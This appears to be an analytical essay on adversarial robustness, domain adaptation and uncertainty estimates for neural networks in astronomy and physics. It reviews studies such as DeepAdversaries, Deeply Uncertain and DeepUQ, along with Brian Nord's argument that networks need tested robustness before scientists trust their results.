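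Later work on galaxies casts doubt on the link between latent distance and robustness. Pandya, Patel and colleagues (2023), in *E(2) Equivariant Neural Networks for Robust Galaxy Morphology Classification*, ran one-pixel attacks on 3,542 real galaxy images, using an ordinary convolutional network and equivariant ones like those later used with SIDDA. The attack flipped the classification of 3.6% of images for the ordinary network and 1.75% for the most robust equivariant one. Yet the flipped images had moved a shorter distance through latent space in the most robust network than in the ordinary one, and about twice as far in another equivariant network, where 3.15% flipped. The team wrote that the expected link "is not observed". These results show that latent distance alone can't rank networks by robustness, but they don't refute the result for ResNet18, because they compare networks of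 different designs.

Pandya and colleagues flipped the classification of under 4% of images, compared with 91% in *DeepAdversaries*, even though they searched for up to 200 rounds per image, more than twice the limit in *DeepAdversaries*. The two experiments used different images, classes, networks and training, so the cause of the difference is unclear. The 91% rate should therefore not be taken as typical of galaxy classifiers.

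Similar caution applies to image classifiers in general. *Boundary thickness and robustness in learning models* (2020) found that the average distance to the decision boundary did not separate more robust models from less robust ones. According to *Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free* (2024), latent distance is a fair substitute for distance in the image itself when the images closest to the boundary by one measure are also the closest by the other. Ćiprijanović and colleagues could have checked for this within each network, for example by testing whether the images with the longest latent distances also took the most rounds to flip.

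### The worst pixel and a random one

The abstract of *DeepAdversaries* says that pixel-level errors "easily flip" a classification. The experiment shows this for pixels chosen by a search but does not establish it for random errors, because the paper reports no test in which pixels changed at random. A successful search does not show how many of an image's 10,000 pixels can flip the classification. If only one can, a change to a random pixel has a 1 in 10,000 chance of hitting it. If 100 can, the chance is 1 in 100.

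Measuring how often accidental pixel changes flip a classification would take far less computing than the attack. The team could have set random pixels to zero, to mimic dead pixels, or to the brightness of a real cosmic-ray hit, and counted the wrong answers with and without adaptation. Image preparation might also reduce the effect of some accidental changes, because it clips the brightest and faintest 0.1% of pixel values. The paper does not specify whether the attack came before or after that step.

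Experiments in other fields suggest that random changes are usually much milder than worst-case changes of the same size. Zhang, Song and colleagues (2024) compared the two in *Is AI Robust Enough for Scientific Research?* Their attack nudges each input value in the direction that increases the network's error. On small photographs, a network's accuracy was 89% with or without random noise but 18% under attack. They also shifted the surface coordinates of an aircraft wing by 3% in a model that predicts air pressure. Random shifts generally left the error below 10%, while the attack almost always pushed it above 10% and sometimes as high as 20%.

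The exceptions were models with few inputs. One model in nuclear physics takes only a temperature as input, so a random change can only raise or lower it and matches the attack half the time. At one temperature, random changes did more damage on average than the attack. A galaxy image in three colours has 30,000 input values, so a random change is much less likely to match an attack. The comparison is only suggestive, though, because these attacks change many values slightly instead of changing one pixel a lot.

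### Tests that fit the instrument

In July 2026, the same group published *Scientific AI systems require domain-aware robustness validation* (Zhang, Song and colleagues, *Cell Reports Physical Science*), which examined models from climate science, quantum chemistry, fluid dynamics, nuclear physics and wireless communication. Small, structured changes to the inputs destabilised predictions in all five fields, even in normally accurate models, but the pattern of failure differed from field to field. That variation supports the decision in *DeepAdversaries* to start from faults that occur in real astronomical images. It also means that a test devised for one science may miss weaknesses that matter in another.

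Particle physicists have found a way to measure robustness that avoids the problem of latent scale. Flek, Janik and colleagues (2025), in *MiniFool*, measure each change against the uncertainty of the instrument. Their search minimises

average of (change in pixel ÷ uncertainty of pixel)² + β × (network's score − target score)²

where β sets the balance between the two terms. The attack therefore succeeds only if a plausible measurement error could change the answer. Multiplying all the uncertainties by a common factor shows how large the errors would have to be before the classification flips.

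Flek and colleagues applied this to seven events that IceCube, a neutrino detector in the Antarctic ice, had identified as probable tau neutrinos. They assumed an uncertainty of 10% in each recorded signal. One event flipped with a smaller change than that, while the other six needed changes about ten times as large, which the experiment rules out. In simulations, events that the network had misclassified usually flipped at or below the normal uncertainty, while correctly classified ones needed much larger changes. The event that flipped easily may therefore be a false detection, which fits the original estimate of 0.5 false detections among the seven.

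The same approach could work for galaxies, since the noise in Y10 and Y1 images is known. Its results would be comparable between networks because the units come from the telescope and not from latent space. Dead pixels and cosmic rays would need a separate test because they lie outside ordinary measurement error.

Altered data can look normal and still fool a network. *Shapes are not enough* (2026) presents an attack that fools particle-physics networks while staying within the known uncertainties and passing the standard comparisons between simulation and data. In *Uncovering Hidden Systematics in Neural Network Models for High Energy Physics* (2026), a classifier trained to separate altered data from ordinary data did little better than guessing. Domain-adversarial training is meant to produce a similar result, so its success does not guarantee that the main classifier is safe from small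 changes.

*Are We Ready for AI-Driven Discovery?* (2026) argues that artificial pixel attacks matter less in physics than in computer vision, but that networks in physics still have the underlying problem of learning shortcuts instead of robust features. It also warns that training a model to withstand known failures may leave it vulnerable to unexpected ones and can reduce its performance. For example, the team had trained the adapted ResNet18 to cope with extra noise, but altering one well-chosen pixel could still change its classification of most of the galaxies tested.

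## Nord's case for robustness before trust

Nord has argued that scientists do not yet know when to trust a neural network's analysis of astronomical data. He told Fermilab (2021) that he had once thought machines might be better suited than people to inspecting astronomical images, but then realised that "we don't know if we can trust those machines". He made his argument most fully in a colloquium at Harvard's Institute for Theory and Computation (ITC) on 8 April 2021. Nord spoke informally, and the automatic transcript garbles some names and terms, so the four steps that follow are a reconstruction of his argument.

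### From past data to doubtful answers

Nord's argument starts with how networks learn, which is from past data. A physicist who expects brightness to rise with mass can fit a line to the measurements, and theory limits the possible answers. A network has almost no physics built in, so its answers depend on its training examples. Nord also counts simulations as past data, because people build them from what they already know.

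Astronomers can't be sure that they have listed every difference between their simulations and the real sky. Nord started to say that listing them all is virtually impossible, then called it "really, really hard" instead.

Nord said that significant bias is almost certain without transfer learning or domain adaptation, and possible even with them. His example was the move from simulations to Sloan images, where he credited adversarial training with a gain of about 20%. This conflates two results from *DeepMerge II*. Adversarial training produced a gain of about that size on noisy simulated images but failed on Sloan images, where the gain came from combining MMD with transfer learning.

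Finally, a measurement needs an error bar that scientists can interpret in the usual way. If a network reports many values with an uncertainty of one standard deviation, about 68% of the true values should lie within the stated ranges.

High accuracy on familiar data therefore does not justify trusting a network's answers about the sky. The first three steps apply to any use of a network, and the fourth adds a condition for measurements.

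One objection is that these steps show only that the errors on real images are unknown, and astronomers could measure them by labelling a random sample of the target survey. If a network classifies 80% of 400 randomly chosen galaxies correctly, its accuracy on the whole survey is 80%, give or take about 2 percentage points, whatever it trained on. Astronomers can also correct for known errors, so a network that classifies individual galaxies poorly can still give the right share of mergers. The adapted DeepMerge network flagged 74% of Sloan mergers and 37% of non-mergers as mergers. If it flagged 44.4% of the galaxies in a similar survey, the share of mergers would be (44.4 − 37)/(74 − 37), or 20%.

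The correction breaks down for rare objects. If only 1% of galaxies were mergers, the network would flag 37.4% of all galaxies, and an error of one percentage point in the 37% would be larger than the signal. Labels are also hardest to obtain for faint and distant galaxies, and a labelled sample of bright ones would differ from the rest of the survey. For some quantities, nobody knows the true value for any real object. Robustness therefore matters most where astronomers have no reliable labels.

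### Finding objects and measuring them

Nord thought some uses of networks were more doubtful than others. He said at Harvard that even if astronomers stopped improving their algorithms, their existing ones would still be a clear win for finding more objects of known kinds. He called measuring quantities from images a "sticky wicket". In a January 2021 interview, Astrobites' *Meet the AAS Keynote Speakers*, he was more cautious about finding objects. He said the main worry was bias between the training sample and the test sample, which scientists had tools to reduce but had not solved.

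One reason to treat the two tasks differently is that people can check what a network finds. Nord told University of Chicago Magazine that astronomers still double-check the results by eye. A false alarm takes them a little time to rule out. A wrong mass is harder to catch because nobody can see the error in the image, and it affects every later calculation that uses that mass.

The failures that *DeepAdversaries* reported later in 2021 count against the more optimistic reading of Nord's claim. Networks trained on ten-year images misclassified more than half of the one-year images, even though every class had appeared in the training data. Astronomers therefore couldn't apply an existing classifier unchanged to a new survey. The results are compatible with the narrower claim that a network can shorten the list of objects for people to inspect. With the Euclid network trained on simulated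 lenses, people would have had to check only about four flagged galaxies for each real lens, but they would not have found the half of the lenses that the network missed.

Counting objects further blurs the distinction between classification and measurement. A merger rate is a measurement derived from classifications, and its accuracy depends on estimates of how many mergers the network misses and how many it falsely identifies. By Nord's standard, merger counts need the same caution as other measurements.

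### Error bars on a pendulum

At Harvard, Nord said that some astronomers were publishing small error bars from networks with little discussion of whether they meant anything. In *Deeply Uncertain*, Caldeira and Nord (2020) had tested such error bars on a problem with a known answer. João Caldeira, then at Fermilab, ran all the computations and wrote most of the paper, while Nord contributed ideas and some of the text.

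The task was to work out the strength of gravity, g, from a swinging pendulum:

g = 4π²L/T²

where L is the pendulum's length and T is the time it takes to swing back and forth. For each simulated pendulum, the network received 13 numbers: the mass, the angle of swing, the length and ten timings of T. The length always had 2% noise, while the noise in the timings varied from one pendulum to another.

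Textbook error propagation gives the right error bar. If each timing has 10% noise, the average of ten has about 3.2%. This doubles to 6.3% because T is squared, and combining it with the 2% from the length gives an uncertainty of 6.6% in g.

Caldeira and Nord compared this with three methods for getting error bars from neural networks. A deep ensemble trains the same network several times from different starting weights. A Bayesian neural network replaces each weight with a range of possible values and draws from it. Concrete dropout switches off randomly chosen neurons each time the network makes a prediction. Each method produced ten predictions per pendulum. The networks also estimated the error due to noise in the data, called *aleatoric* uncertainty. The disagreement among the ten predictions gave an estimate of the uncertainty in the model itself, called *epistemic* uncertainty.

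The table shows the correlation, averaged over six runs, between the networks' estimates of the noise error and the textbook estimates. A value of 1 means the two rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means they are unrelated.

| Method | Timing noise 1–5% | Timing noise 1–10% | Timing noise 1–20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble | 0.00 | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| Concrete dropout | 0.08 | 0.74 | 0.82 |
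| Bayesian network | 0.00 | −0.01 | 0.72 |

When the noise varied little, all three methods gave every pendulum roughly the same percentage error. Caldeira and Nord attribute this to a network first learning the average of its training examples and getting beyond it only if the examples vary enough. A standard calibration check can miss the problem, because the right share of true values may lie within the error bars overall even when the bars are too wide for clean data and too narrow for noisy data. Even with the widest range of noise, the networks tended to overstate small errors and understate large ones.

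The second test used pendulums unlike those in training, which had g between 5 and 15 m/s² and lengths between 0.2 and 0.8 m. When the true g was above 15 m/s², the networks predicted values near the top of the training range but never above it, and their error bars were far too small. If an astronomer used such a network on an object outside the known range, it would place the object within that range and understate the uncertainty.

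Changing only the length did less damage. Caldeira and Nord scored miscalibration from 0 (perfect) to 0.5 (worst). At lengths of 1.2 to 1.6 m, concrete dropout scored 0.21, the Bayesian network 0.067 and the ensemble 0.035. They concluded that every method had failed to detect how far the inputs had shifted. That is harsh on the ensemble in this case, because its score had risen only from 0.026 on familiar lengths to 0.035. They recommended ensembles overall and advised scientists to check that a network's error bars vary from one example to the next.

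Nevin, Ćiprijanović and Nord (2024), in *DeepUQ*, extended the test to a simple straight-line problem and to predicting total brightness from small simulated galaxy images. They compared ensembles with evidential regression, which obtains both kinds of uncertainty from a single network. The error bars grew with the noise in every experiment, but they were the right size in only 7 of 12 experiments with ensembles and 2 of 12 with evidential regression. Both methods did worst with heavy noise in the image pixels, the case most like real astronomy. Error bars counted as the right size if the true uncertainty lay within one standard deviation of their average, so widely scattered error bars were more likely to pass.

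These toy problems can't show how large the errors would be on a real survey. They do support Nord's warning against using such methods off the shelf, because methods that fail on a pendulum need checking before anyone relies on them for galaxies.

### Adaptation and error bars together

In 2021 Nord won a five-year, $2.5 million award from the US Department of Energy to develop AI-based statistical tools for cosmology. He planned to build on simulation-based inference, which he described to Fermilab as simulating the universe under different physical models until the results match the observations. The method depends on realistic simulations, so it is directly vulnerable to domain shift.

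A later paper that Nord co-authored, *Domain-Adaptive Neural Posterior Estimation for Strong Gravitational Lens Analysis* (Swierc, Tamargo-Arizmendi and colleagues, 2024), tested whether domain adaptation helps. The team trained a network for this kind of inference on almost noiseless simulated lenses, then tested it on simulated lenses with the noise of the Dark Energy Survey. The network estimated quantities including the Einstein radius, the angular size of the ring or arcs that a lens produces, which depends on the lens's mass. The true radii ranged from 1 to 3 arcseconds.

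Without adaptation, the estimates were off by 0.05 arcseconds on average, with a scatter of about 0.26, and the error bars were much too small. Adding an MMD penalty cut the average offset to 0.006 and the scatter to about 0.04, and made the error bars well calibrated. The detailed results from Swierc and colleagues show that the 0.26 is the scatter, though they describe it as the bias. Their claim that accuracy improved by one to two orders of magnitude fits the offsets, but the scatter shrank by a factor of 2.5 to 11, depending on the quantity.

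A simpler network, which gives one value and one error bar, benefited less. In *Neural network prediction of strong lensing systems with domain adaptation*, Agarwal, Ćiprijanović and Nord (2024) report that MMD nearly halved the average error on noisy images, from 0.082 to 0.043 arcseconds, in one selected model. Across five sets of starting weights, the median error on noisy images fell by about 21%, from 0.059 to 0.046, while the median error on clean images rose from 0.016 to 0.039.

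Adaptation made the error bars match the actual errors more closely. In the selected model, the average error on noisy images was more than three times the reported uncertainty before adaptation and slightly smaller than it afterward. But across the five adapted models, the median uncertainty was 0.063 arcseconds for both clean and noisy images. A scientist would expect smaller error bars on clean images, which contain more information. Adaptation trains a network to ignore whatever distinguishes the two sets, which here was the noise that the error bars are supposed to reflect. Adaptation doesn't always have this effect, since the adapted network of Swierc and colleagues remained more precise on clean images and well calibrated on both.

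Both lens studies changed only the noise, but in *Domain Adaptive Graph Neural Networks for Constraining Cosmological Parameters* (2023), Roncoli, Voetberg and colleagues, with Nord in a supervising role, changed the physics. They used graph neural networks, which treat galaxies as linked points in space, to estimate the density of matter in a simulated universe. They trained each network on one family of simulations and tested it on another that models supernovae and black holes differently.

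Adaptation reduced the relative error by up to 28%. To judge the error bars, Roncoli and colleagues divided each error by its error bar, squared the results and averaged them. The average should be close to 1. Adaptation lowered it from 59 to 18 in one direction and from 186 to 20 in the other. Even at 18, the typical error was more than four times the error bar, which is far too large for a scientific measurement.

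This experiment also points to a limit of robustness. If both families of simulations share a mistaken assumption about how galaxies form, a network could be robust, giving consistent answers on both, and still be wrong about the real universe. Comparing its answers across simulations would not expose the mistake, so scientists also need an independent check against observations.

### What a trustworthy paper should contain

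Nord proposed two standards at Harvard. The first was that astronomers should share benchmark datasets, so that a claim to have a better model doesn't depend on each team's choice of data. The second was that papers should report more than accuracy. Nord said that early papers showing that a network could classify stars and galaxies had been necessary, but that the field had moved past them. He wanted new papers to show which parts of an image influence the result, and how the answers change when the data, including the training data, change. He was drafting guidance on this with the astronomers Josh Peek and Michelle Ntampaka.

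By Nord's own argument, a shared benchmark is limited because it soon becomes familiar data. It would test robustness only if it included images that differed from the training set in ways the competing teams did not know in advance.

Jakeman, Barba and colleagues (2025), in *Verification and Validation for Trustworthy Scientific Machine Learning*, make 16 recommendations that overlap heavily with Nord's. They write mainly about models that speed up or replace physical simulations. Their recommendations include comparing a model with alternatives, explaining its predictions, and reporting how much the results vary with the random seed. *DeepAdversaries* used a single seed, so it would not meet the last of these.

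Jakeman and colleagues instead want researchers to state a model's purpose and the conditions of its use, then test it on independent data against requirements set for that purpose. A model that fails on one-year images could still pass if astronomers used it only on ten-year images. This approach supports the objection that measured errors can replace general robustness.

Jakeman and colleagues also acknowledge a limit of that approach. One of their examples is a model of a Greenland glacier, which scientists can test against the past decade but want to use for predictions about 2100. They write that there are still no reliable ways to estimate the error when pure machine-learning models extrapolate like this. Astronomers face the same difficulty with galaxies too faint or distant to label.

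The National Academies' *Foundation Model Challenges* (2025), which concerns large pretrained models at the US Department of Energy, treats validation as a matter of degree. If a model is unreliable under some conditions, scientists should use it only under conditions where the evidence is sufficient, or only in an advisory role. Nord's distinction fits this scheme well, since a network could suggest lenses for people to inspect before anyone trusted it to measure them.

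### Whether the work is worth doing

Nord asked his Harvard audience to judge whether gains of 10 to 20% justified a couple of years of work, referring to DeepMerge's advantage over random forests and the later gain from adaptation. The answer depends on whether a gain makes a new use possible. Raising accuracy on Sloan images to 69% did not produce a usable merger finder. In the lens experiment by Swierc and colleagues, however, adaptation replaced misleading error bars with sound ones. Where real examples exist, labelling them may be a better use of the effort, as the Euclid lens search suggests.

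Nord also worried about where better algorithms might be used. He compared the gap between simulated and real galaxies with the bias in Labeled Faces in the Wild, a standard face-recognition training set made up mainly of photographs of men and light-skinned people. In both cases, the training data poorly represent some of the data the model will be used on. A misclassified galaxy harms nobody, but Nord said biased face recognition had sent people to jail.

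Fixing the bias would not settle whether police should use face recognition at all. Rebecca Nevin, who later led the *DeepUQ* study, suggested in the discussion that being interpretable doesn't make a model ethical, and Nord agreed completely. He saw interpretability as preparation for regulation, because it lets scientists tell policymakers what a model does. He said society could still decide against a technology, and at least 13 cities had already barred their own agencies from using face recognition.

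Another audience member, Evan Bauer, objected that astronomers' contribution to AI was tiny compared with Google's or Facebook's. Nord accepted that he couldn't stop anyone from reusing a method he had published. But he thought a seemingly small contribution could have a large effect, and he compared the question of astronomers' responsibility to the one scientists faced early in the atomic age.
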